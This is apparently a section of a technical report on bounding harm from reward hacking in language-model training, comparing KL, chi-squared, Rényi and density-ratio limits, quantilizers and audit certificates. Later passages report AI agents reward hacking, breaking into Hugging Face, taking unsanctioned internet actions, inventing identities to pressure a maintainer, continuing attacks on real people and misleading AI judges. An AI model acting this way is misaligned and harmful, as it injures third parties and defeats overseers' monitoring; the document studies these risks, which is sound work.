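Chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An output that has become a million times more likely therefore counts as a million in the chi-squared average but only as 13.8 in the KL average.

Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, which is greater than 1 here:

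D_α = ln(average of ratio^α under the base policy) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. It approaches KL as α falls towards 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. It never falls as α rises, so a limit of 0.01 is stricter at a higher order. A density-ratio cap K is the strictest of these limits, since under it the new policy can't make any output more than K times as likely as the old policy does.

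For each limit, the table shows how likely a rare event can become and what condition the distribution of harm under the base policy must meet for the limit to bound average harm.

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability for a one-in-a-million event | Highest probability for a one-in-a-trillion event | Requirement on base harm | Average harm is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A maximum, B | Base average + 0.01 × B |
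| KL of 0.01 nats | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | Finite exponential average | The Donsker–Varadhan bound |
| χ² of 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ | Finite variance | Base average + √(0.01 × variance) |
| Rényi of order 3, 0.01 nats | 0.000027 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | Finite average of harm^1.5 | The Hölder bound given below |
| Density ratio of 1.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² | Finite average | 1.01 × base average |

An event with harm h adds about h times its new probability to average harm. Under a chi-squared limit, an event with a small base probability p can reach a probability of about √(χ² × p), so the harm it adds stays bounded as long as h²p does. This is guaranteed if harm has a finite variance under the base policy. Under a density-ratio cap of K, the new probability is at most Kp, so only hp has to stay bounded, and a finite average harm under the base policy is enough. Rényi limits of order below 2 fall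 between KL and chi-squared and require more than a finite variance.

### Chi-squared divergence needs a finite variance

The chi-squared bound has a short proof. Let w be the density ratio, X the harm of an output, and μ average harm under the base policy. The rise in average harm is the base-policy average of (w − 1)X. Since w − 1 averages zero, replacing X with X − μ changes nothing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (w − 1)(X − μ) is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)², which is χ², times the average of (X − μ)², which is the variance. So

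rise in average harm ≤ √(χ² × variance).

For the Pareto tail of 1/t³ used earlier, average harm is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. A χ² of 0.01 therefore allows average harm to rise by at most 0.087. One policy reaches this limit exactly, by multiplying the probability of each output by 1 + 0.115 × (harm − 1.5). Outputs with a harm of 1,000 become about 116 times likelier, but they were so rare originally that they add very little to the average.

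A limit of any ordinary size on chi-squared divergence (χ²) excludes the policies that had severe missed failures despite a small KL divergence. The policy that moves probability beyond a threshold of 10⁴ has a χ² of about 400,000. Raising the threshold to 10⁶ lowers KL but raises χ² to about 250 million.

If the variance of harm is infinite, a limit on chi-squared divergence fails just as a limit on KL does. Suppose the probability that harm exceeds t is 1/t^1.5, so that average harm is 3. With a χ² of 0.01, moving probability beyond a threshold t can add at least about 0.1 × t^(1/4) to average harm. This increase is about 3 at a threshold of one million and 100 at one trillion, and it grows without limit as t rises.

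A finite variance can also be very large. In the medicine example, where overdoses rise from 1% to 2% of answers, χ² is 0.0103 and the standard deviation of harm is about 995. The bound then allows average harm to rise by 101. It actually rises by 99.99, so the bound holds even though overdoses double.

A chi-squared penalty removes one weakness of KL penalties, which is that extremely harmful policies can fall just short of the optimum. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the base policy averages 0.7, and the developer maximises the average score minus 0.1 × χ². No policy can gain more than 0.3 in average score, so any policy that does at least as well as the base policy on this objective has a χ² of at most 3. By the bound above, its average harm with the Pareto tail is then at most 3.0, twice the base value. This limit covers every such policy, including those that training reaches by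 accident.

### When the score correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the same inequality to the error in a proxy reward. They observe that designers choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour, so the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy. They call it reward hacking when optimising such a proxy lowers true reward below the base policy's level.

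Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in both rewards in base-policy standard deviations. Their Theorem 5.1 is then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

This is because the standardised proxy is the sum of r times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so by the chi-squared bound its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

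For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 0.25, the remainder can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of the proxy's gain. If the proxy has gained 0.4, true reward has gained at least 0.125, but if the proxy has gained only 0.2, true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.125. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to guarantee an improvement, but a developer can check whether the right-hand side is positive.

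The guarantee covers average true reward, measured in standard deviations. Rare severe harms can make the standard deviation of true reward large, and then a loss of 0.125 standard deviations is large too. Heavy tails also make r and the standard deviation hard to measure. With a tail of 1/t³, the variance is finite, but most samples will underestimate it because they miss the extreme outputs that contribute much of it.

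### Actions and states

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy leads to reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, a policy steers a few autonomous cars. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter commutes, so without a penalty the policy learns to block motorway on-ramps, which keeps the cars already on the motorway moving fast. In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits some political costs. In a third environment, a policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. In a fourth, a policy writes chatbot answers that are scored by a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for true reward. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

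The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
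| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The choice between KL and chi-squared usually mattered less than what the penalty applied to. For the chatbot, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. When only changes in states were penalised, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato grid. The researchers also report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe.

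The insulin results show why states matter. A penalty on actions compares how the two policies would act in the same situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the base policy by that measure, but the reductions add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states detects this change because it compares how often the two policies reach each glucose level. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

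When a chatbot writes one answer to one prompt, the whole answer is the action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. The same problem arises if a developer applies a chi-squared limit to each token. If χ² is 0.01 at every token, the divergence for a 500-token answer can reach 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. With the Pareto tail, average harm could then rise by 10.4, compared with 0.087 if the 0.01 limit applied to the whole answer.

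### Rényi divergence needs a moment that depends on its order

Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives a bound for any order α above 1:

average harm ≤ e^((α−1)D_α/α) × (base average of harm^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α).

The bound uses the average of harm squared at order 2 and the average of harm^1.5 at order 3, and the exponent approaches 1 as the order increases. If the probability that harm exceeds t falls as 1/tᵃ, this average is finite when the order is greater than a/(a − 1). The order must therefore be above 1.5 for a tail of 1/t³, above 3 for a tail of 1/t^1.5, and above about 7 for the distribution behind the 80/20 rule, where a is about 1.16.

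This form of the bound is convenient but slightly loose. At order 3, with the 1/t³ tail and a divergence of 0.01 nats, it limits average harm to 1.60. With zero divergence it gives 1.59, although average harm is then exactly 1.5.

Finance researchers worked out these conditions well before the question arose for language models, because they wanted to know how wrong a risk estimate could be if the market model was wrong. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) defined model risk as the highest expected loss over all distributions within a given divergence of the estimated one, and gave formulas for KL and many other divergences. Glasserman and Xu (2014) used KL for the same purpose. The thesis *Financial Portfolio Risk Management* sets out the method in detail and states that KL requires losses with exponentially bounded tails. For heavier tails, it uses a divergence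 of order α, which requires the loss to the power α/(α − 1) to have a finite average, the same condition as in Hölder's inequality.

*Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) starts with a Pareto distribution and an investor who believes its average should be higher, then looks for the closest distribution with that higher average. The usual KL method multiplies each probability by an exponential, which makes the average infinite however small the exponent. No closest distribution exists under KL divergence, because distributions with the higher average exist at every KL divergence above zero, by Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues. The paper instead uses polynomial divergence, which is equivalent to Rényi divergence for this purpose.

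Tightening a limit does not make up for choosing the wrong divergence. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) studied how fast the worst-case probability of exceeding t falls as t grows. The rate depends on the order α and the original tail, but not on the size of the limit, so making the limit ten times smaller lowers the probabilities without changing the rate. If the original tail is 1/t³, the worst-case probability falls like 1/t^1.5 at order 2 and like 1/t^2.4 at order 5, but only logarithmically under KL.

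Kruse and colleagues consider Rényi divergence too restrictive for some financial risks. An insurer who uses a lognormal model but is unsure of the type of tail would understate the danger with a Rényi limit, because the limit allows lognormals with slightly heavier tails but excludes power laws. The same restriction helps a developer who enforces the limit on a policy. But the objection still applies to the base policy, since the developer has to estimate its harm from data and may mistake a power law for a lognormal.

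Kruse and colleagues therefore designed divergences between KL and Rényi, tailored to a given tail. For tails like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1, the divergence is roughly the average, under the new policy, of ln w raised to a power slightly above 1/θ. Because the logarithm of an event's rarity is t^θ, that power is just enough to stop the new policy from making severe events so likely that average harm becomes infinite. A developer who knew that harm had such a tail could use this limit to permit more change than a chi-squared limit would.

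### The 2026 theorem on Rényi limits

Zhang and colleagues use a divergence of nearly the same form in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds*. They prove that a Rényi limit prevents the runaway reward that Kwa and colleagues found under KL. Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that reward is sub-Weibull, which means that for some θ and some scale C, the probability of deviating from the average by more than t is at most 2e^(−(t/C)^θ). A θ of 2 gives tails like those of a bell curve, a θ of 1 gives exponential tails, and a θ below 1 permits heavy ones. The theorem then limits the gain in average reward to

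C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends on α and θ.

This assumption excludes every power law, because a tail such as 1/t³ eventually exceeds any function of the form e^(−t^θ). The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Pareto example, but the chi-squared and Hölder bounds do.

The limit also stays well above zero when the policy has not changed. With θ at one half and order 2, it still allows a gain of at least 8.9 × C. It rules out unlimited reward, but it cannot show that a small change in policy has a small effect. The chi-squared bound can show this, and it applies here because every sub-Weibull quantity has a finite variance. At large divergences, the limit of Zhang and colleagues does better because it grows more slowly. Going from 10 to 20 nats at order 2 multiplies it by less than 4 when θ is one half, but multiplies the chi-squared limit by almost 150.

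The theorem applies to the proxy reward, which here is the judge's score. The same inequality would hold for harm if harm were sub-Weibull, but the scores don't imply that it is.

The paper also derives the optimal policy under a Rényi limit. At order 2, the policy drops outputs with scores below some cut-off and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to its score above the cut-off. The factor for an output 10 points above the cut-off is ten times the factor for an output 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the ratio would be e⁹, or about 8,100. The Rényi limit restrains extreme scores because the factor grows linearly with score instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the cut-off with this restraint, but the cut-off only removes low-scoring outputs.

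### Caps on the density ratio

A density-ratio cap K is the easiest limit to interpret. If average harm under the base policy is finite, it can grow at most K-fold. The optimal policy for bounded scores has the same kind of limit, but here the limit holds whatever the judge's scores are, because the cap applies to the policy itself.

The worst case is often much lower than K times the base average. As Kruse and colleagues explain, the worst policy under a cap gives K times the base probability to the most harmful 1/K of outputs and none to the rest. Its average harm is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance that averages losses over a stated worst fraction of cases. With the 1/t³ tail and a cap of 1,000, the CVaR is 15, while K times the base average is 1,500. In the medicine example with a cap of 2, all the harm already lies in the worst half of answers, so both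 are about 201.

Best-of-n selection has such a cap. A developer who draws n outputs and keeps one can select a given output only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Drawing 16 outputs therefore raises average harm at most 16-fold, even if the judge prefers harmful outputs. Zhang and colleagues calculate the Rényi divergence of best-of-n at every order, and at the highest orders it is ln n, which matches this cap.

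How close selection comes to the cap depends on the tail. Suppose the judge always picks the most harmful of 16 outputs. With the 1/t³ tail, average harm rises only from 1.5 to 3.4, because the worst of 16 draws is usually not very extreme. In the medicine example, the dangerous answer is common enough to turn up in a small batch, so overdoses rise from 1% to 15% of the selected answers, and average harm rises from 100 to about 1,490, nearly the full factor of 16.

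The cap applies to each selection separately, so repeated selections compound. An agent that keeps the better of two options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to imitate its own best-of-4 outputs five times in a row can multiply an output's probability by up to 1,024.

### Quantilizers

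Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which makes the cap explicit, as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash if its goal does not mention one. A quantilizer with parameter q ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top share q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth, so it takes no action more than ten times as often as the base policy does.

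Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for harm that the score omits. If this hidden harm averages at most k under the base policy, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Unless we know more about the hidden harm, no other strategy with the same largest density ratio can guarantee a better result. A strategy that takes even one action the base policy never takes has no guarantee, because nothing limits the hidden harm of that action.

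Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q at 1/16 have the same cap of 16, but the quantilizer's choices score higher on average. Their average rank by score is the 96.9th percentile, compared with the 94.1st for best-of-16. If the judge ranked outputs by harm, the quantilizer would also do slightly more damage. With the 1/t³ tail, its average harm would be 3.8, and that of best-of-16 would be 3.4.

The guarantee can fail if the score leaves out large benefits as well as large harms. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000. The hidden effects average zero, so the base policy looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q at one half could choose only the losing actions. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee. Measuring harm separately from benefit,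 as a number that is never negative, avoids this problem.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple control tasks and games, with human demonstrations as the base policy. Quantilizers beat agents that fully optimised the proxy in all three. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in a task where the agent learns to hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The tests are weak evidence about the cap itself, because Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations and nothing kept the networks' density ratios below 1/q.

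### What the stricter limits cost

A developer who cannot enforce a limit by construction has to estimate the divergence, and the stricter divergences depend most on outputs that rarely appear in a sample. For the policy with a threshold of 10⁶, the sampling problem described earlier is far worse for χ² than for KL. A batch with no extreme output gives an estimated χ² of about zero, although the true value is 250 million. Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate the divergence between states directly, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its outputs to estimate the density ratio. Those estimates are unlikely to be reliable for states that neither policy reached during training.

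With language models, a partial remedy is for a developer with access to both models to calculate each answer's density ratio before release, discard any answer with a ratio above K, and draw again. The released answers then follow a policy whose ratio is at most K divided by the share of answers that pass. This may be impractical for long answers. At a KL divergence of 5 nats, the average log ratio is 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 150, so a cap of 10 could reject most answers, including many that differ from the base policy's answers only in wording.

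Strict limits also restrict useful learning. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, and training should raise that to 50%. This requires a density ratio of at least 50 and a χ² of at least 24, but a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. With the 1/t³ tail, capping the density ratio at 50 still keeps average harm below 5.6, which may be acceptable in exchange for a much more capable model. With the tail of the 80/20 rule, average harm could rise from about 7 to 211 under the same cap. A developer therefore needs to know something about the tail of harm before deciding how much the policy may change.

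The limit must also be set relative to the policy whose harm the developer measured. Suppose each new version of a model can make an output at most 1.2 times as likely as the previous version did. After 50 versions, an output could be 9,100 times as likely as it was originally.

All these bounds start from harm under the base policy, so they don't help if the base policy is already dangerous. If the base policy causes average harm of 100, a cap of 2 permits average harm of 200. If base harm has no finite average, even an unchanged policy has unlimited expected harm. Base harm is also easy to underestimate. If one answer in 10,000 is an overdose with a harm of 10,000, overdoses add 1 to average harm, but a calibration set of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none. The developer would then estimate the harm from overdoses as zero and calculate a bound of zero on that harm, whatever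 the cap.

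## Are the errors of real reward models and judges heavy-tailed?

The bounds on average harm all depend on a tail under the base policy, and researchers have published few measurements of such tails. These mostly cover the scores of fairly small reward models, and those scores look light-tailed. There appear to be no published measurements of the tail of a language-model judge's errors, or of the tail of the harm AI systems cause.

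### Scores under ordinary sampling

Kwa and colleagues made the main measurements in 2024 on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. In one test, both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. (The paper's text lists Llama 7B-chat as a scorer instead of Starling, but the plots and results are for Starling.) In another, Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and Starling scored them.

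The researchers looked for heavy tails with two kinds of plot. A Q-Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution, such as a bell curve or an exponential. If the two match, the points form a straight line, and if the scores have a heavier tail, the line bends upwards at the top. A Hill plot shows the average logarithm of the ratio between each of the highest scores and the lowest of them, which is the cut-off. For a power-law tail of 1/tᵃ, this average settles near 1/a as the cut-off rises.

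The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. Their tail was heavier than a bell curve's, and one outlier on the exponential Q-Q plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the higher scores.

If that estimate reflected a power law, the tail would fall off as 1/t⁵. But an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, gives an average Hill estimate of about 0.18 for its top 1% of values, so an estimate of 0.20 does little to distinguish a heavy tail from a light one. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate without changing how heavy the tail is, and a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point.

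A Hill plot can also miss a heavy tail. For a tail of e^(−√t), which is heavy enough for Theorem 1, the Hill estimate averages about 0.37 for the top 1% of values and 0.20 for the top 0.01%, and it keeps falling towards zero further into the tail. Kwa and colleagues argue that the plot for the Llama texts would settle if the tail were heavy, but this is true only of power laws. Their exponential Q-Q plot is better evidence of a light tail, because it bends downwards, which means that Starling's highest scores were lower than an exponential tail would produce.

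Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, because a chatbot is a more realistic base policy than a random choice of tokens. That seems right, although a text that continues five random tokens is not a typical answer to a user's question either. Also, 16,000 samples give almost no information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000.

### Searching for high scores

To get beyond what sampling can reach, Kwa and colleagues also ran the automatic search mentioned earlier. The best text it found scored 2.24, while the Llama texts averaged −0.33. The natural logarithm of its probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Since ln 0.01 is −4.61, the cost and the gain are

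KL ≈ 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats,

gain in average score = 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

The paper reports the same results but has a wrong sign in each calculation. As printed, its formulas give a negative KL divergence, which is impossible, and a gain of 0.019.

A gain of 0.0257 is very small for a divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a developer could keep only the highest-scoring one in about 630,000 outputs, which would raise the average score by almost five standard deviations if scores followed a bell curve. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows the text to appear once in 130,000 responses, so it would need a score of about 130,000 to raise the average by 1.

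The search therefore found nothing that could cause catastrophic Goodhart, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues accept that a stronger search might find much higher scores. Earlier researchers had used OpenAI's reward models to show that too much optimisation lowers true utility. Kwa and colleagues leave open whether those models have heavy-tailed errors, even though the open models do not.

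### From scores to errors

Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. The score is the sum of true utility and error, so if the two are independent, a heavy-tailed error makes the score heavy-tailed. If utility and error are both heavy-tailed, the score can be light-tailed only if they largely cancel out, which Kwa and colleagues call unusual and do not expect in practice.

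This cancellation may be unusual for ordinary answers, but it occurs when a judge misses a severe failure. If the judge gives an overdose an ordinary score, making the overdose ten times as harmful makes the error about ten times as large but leaves the score unchanged. If missed harm exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the error exceeds t with about the same probability, even though the scores can follow a normal distribution.

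Measuring these errors requires an independent estimate of how good or harmful each output is. Kwa and colleagues measured only the scores, and a larger sample of scores would not reveal the errors. Their results are good evidence that these two reward models rarely give ordinary text extreme scores, but weak evidence about how wrong the models' scores for harmful answers can be.

### Heavy tails during training

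Zhang and colleagues accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and the one they trained for their experiments did too. They therefore made its scores heavy-tailed, either by raising them to a high power, as in the runs described earlier, or by adding random noise. In a further experiment, they trained a model to exploit a reward model's errors and examined the resulting scores.

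All the experiments used GRPO, a training method that has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. A separate reward model again stands in for true utility, and the researchers call its score the "gold" reward.

| Source of the heavy tail | Trained model | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Rényi orders | With a KL penalty | With a Rényi penalty |
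|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores raised to a power of 6, 8 or 10 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | A reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 2 to 10 | Proxy generally kept rising; gold rose, then fell sharply | Gold generally rose, then levelled off |
| Random noise added to scores | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same model, plus noise | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | No run listed | Gold generally rose, then levelled off |
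| Exploitation of the reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | An OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa | 2 and 4 | Proxy kept rising; gold rose, then fell | Both generally rose, then levelled off |

These results fit the paper's theorem that a Rényi limit prevents runaway reward, but they are weaker evidence for Rényi penalties than they look, because a heavier KL penalty might also have prevented the fall in gold reward. Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty's weight β at 1 throughout. Since Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at orders above 1, the Rényi penalty was at least as strong as the KL penalty for every policy. They report no run with a heavier KL penalty.

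Raising scores to a high power also changes more than the tail. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 0.5 into 0.004, so it removes most of the difference between ordinary answers. This lost information may explain part of the fall in gold reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extreme scores dominated the training updates. But GRPO in its usual form divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so in a group of four even a score of a billion counts as less than 2. If they kept this step, extreme scores could not have dominated through size alone.

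Their tail figures for these runs cover very low scores, whereas catastrophic Goodhart concerns very high ones. They average e^(−0.4 × score), which gives most weight to the lowest scores, and find that the eighth power makes this average about 3.2 million times as large under a KL penalty. Most of that average comes from scores near −47, which the eighth power produces from an ordinary original score of about −1.6.

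The noise experiment avoids the distortion of ordinary scores, but it does not test errors that a policy can exploit. The noise averages zero for every answer, so it does not make the reward model consistently overrate any answer, and a policy cannot use it to raise its expected reward. Zhang and colleagues write that KL penalties also did worse in this setting, but the runs they list all use Rényi orders of 2 or more.

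The exploitation experiment is the most relevant to real judges because nobody altered the scores. It trained on 5,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. With the KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than a bell curve's. The Rényi penalties reduced this effect, most strongly at order 4. High-scoring outputs in such attacks can be nonsense, so this was a failure of usefulness rather than severe harm.

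An exponential tail is heavier than a bell curve's but not heavy in the sense of Theorem 1, so a tail heavier than a bell curve's need not satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem also concerns scores under the base policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured them after training had begun to change the policy. Suppose scores under the base policy follow a bell curve, and the model learns during training to write a kind of nonsense that scores ten standard deviations above average. Once it writes this nonsense 5% of the time, the scores have a long upper tail, even though the base policy's tail was light.

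A sample from the base policy can look harmless to a developer because the base policy almost never writes the outputs that training will later make common. Kwa and colleagues sampled ordinary text and found light tails, while Zhang and colleagues trained against a newer reward model and found scores much larger than expected under a bell curve. The two results are compatible because they describe different distributions of text.

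### Errors of language-model judges

The studies of language-model judges described earlier measured how often a judge is wrong, but not how severe the failures it missed were.

A judge that marks answers from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most nine points, so the tail of its error in points is not very informative. It would be more useful to know how its miss rate, the share of failures it misses, changes with their severity. Suppose harm exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If the judge misses 1% of failures at every level of severity, missed harm exceeds t with probability 0.01/t³. Severe missed failures are then a hundred times rarer than severe failures overall, but the tail is just as heavy. If the miss rate falls in proportion to 1/t, the tail of missed harm falls like 1/t⁴, which is still a power law. The tail would be light only if the miss rate fell at least exponentially with severity.

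Judges probably miss a smaller share of severe failures than of mild ones, because a tenfold overdose is easier to spot than a slightly wrong dose. But severe failures by agents can come with elaborate justifications. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI models to help analyse how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR's models may have been easier to persuade because they were similar to those involved in the attack.

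This is one researcher's remark about one incident, and it does not give a miss rate, but it is a reason not to assume that judges catch nearly all of the worst failures just because they are severe.

### The distribution of harm

A complete record of a judge's errors would not show whether harm is heavy-tailed, because harm also depends on what happens after the judge accepts an output. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications. That is a good reason to take heavy-tailed harm seriously for an agent that trades shares, but it is weak evidence about the harm from a chatbot that summarises forum posts.

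Agents that act on the internet are a harder case, because the same action can do very different amounts of damage. If an agent inserts malicious code into a program, the harm depends on how many people install it, which could be a dozen or many millions. Any upper limit on the harm is far too high to be useful.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, is one of the more detailed published records of severe behaviour by agents. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world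 harm.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of runs (10 of 122), and this rate does not depend on how serious the actions were. Suppose each of the ten runs did a harm of 1 because people had to spend time investigating and cleaning up. Average harm over all 122 runs would then be 0.08. If the maintainer had approved the code in one of them and the resulting harm had been 10,000, average harm would have been 82, but the rate would still have been 8.2%. These harm figures are arbitrary, but the example is realistic in one respect, because AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

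The 8.2% rate is also hard to generalise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

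The 19 actions were also not independent. Most came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. The binomial bound behind a judge's certificate assumes that cases are independent, which is false if one agent's behaviour makes the next agent's misbehaviour more likely.

Severe actions would be less of a problem if agents became much less likely to take them as the stakes rose. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which AISI tested something close to this. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and in some cases the model agreed that an attack would be harmful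 and then continued it. Since the summary placed the model in the middle of an attack, the result does not show how often it would start one. Anthropic says its own monitoring would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, that monitoring would miss few failures of this kind, but the claim comes from the developer and gives no measured rate.

Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. In a later AISI simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters, and warns that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. But if the difference is real, an estimate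 of the tail of harm for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far too low for its successor.

Larger records may soon become available. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, but gives no rate. Counting the incidents in those transcripts would give a better estimate of how often agents misbehave. Estimating the tail of harm would also require grading how much damage each incident did or could have done.

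## What would a certificate need in order to limit severe failures?

A certificate that limits severe failures has to cover failures so rare that an auditor may never see one. If an auditor reads n randomly chosen outputs and finds no failure, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of finding no failures in n outputs is about 5%. A clean audit of 500 outputs therefore supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.6%, and a clean audit of 10,000 supports one of about 0.03%.

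Such a limit can be true and still allow great harm. If a single failure can do harm of a million, a failure rate of 0.03% allows average harm of 300. The earlier policy with a threshold of 10⁶ would usually pass a 10,000-case audit, because only about 16 in a million of its outputs are extreme. The auditor would need about 190,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Reviewers may not have to read all 190,000 outputs. Under this policy, the extreme outputs are about 16 trillion times as likely as under the base policy, and all others are very slightly less likely. The density-ratio check described earlier could therefore pick out the few that need reading. It would flag harmful outputs that training had made more common, but not those that the base policy already produced as often. After ordinary training, it would also flag many harmless outputs.

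### Why an audit needs an assumption about harm

A sample cannot put an upper limit on average harm without some assumption about how bad outputs can be. Suppose a policy is harmless except that one output in a million does harm h. About 99% of the time, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no harmful one and looks like a sample from a harmless policy. Average harm is h/1,000,000, which can be arbitrarily large, so a method that must be right for every h cannot give a finite upper limit after a clean sample. This follows from the Bahadur–Savage theorem of 1956, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies to distribution-free methods in general.

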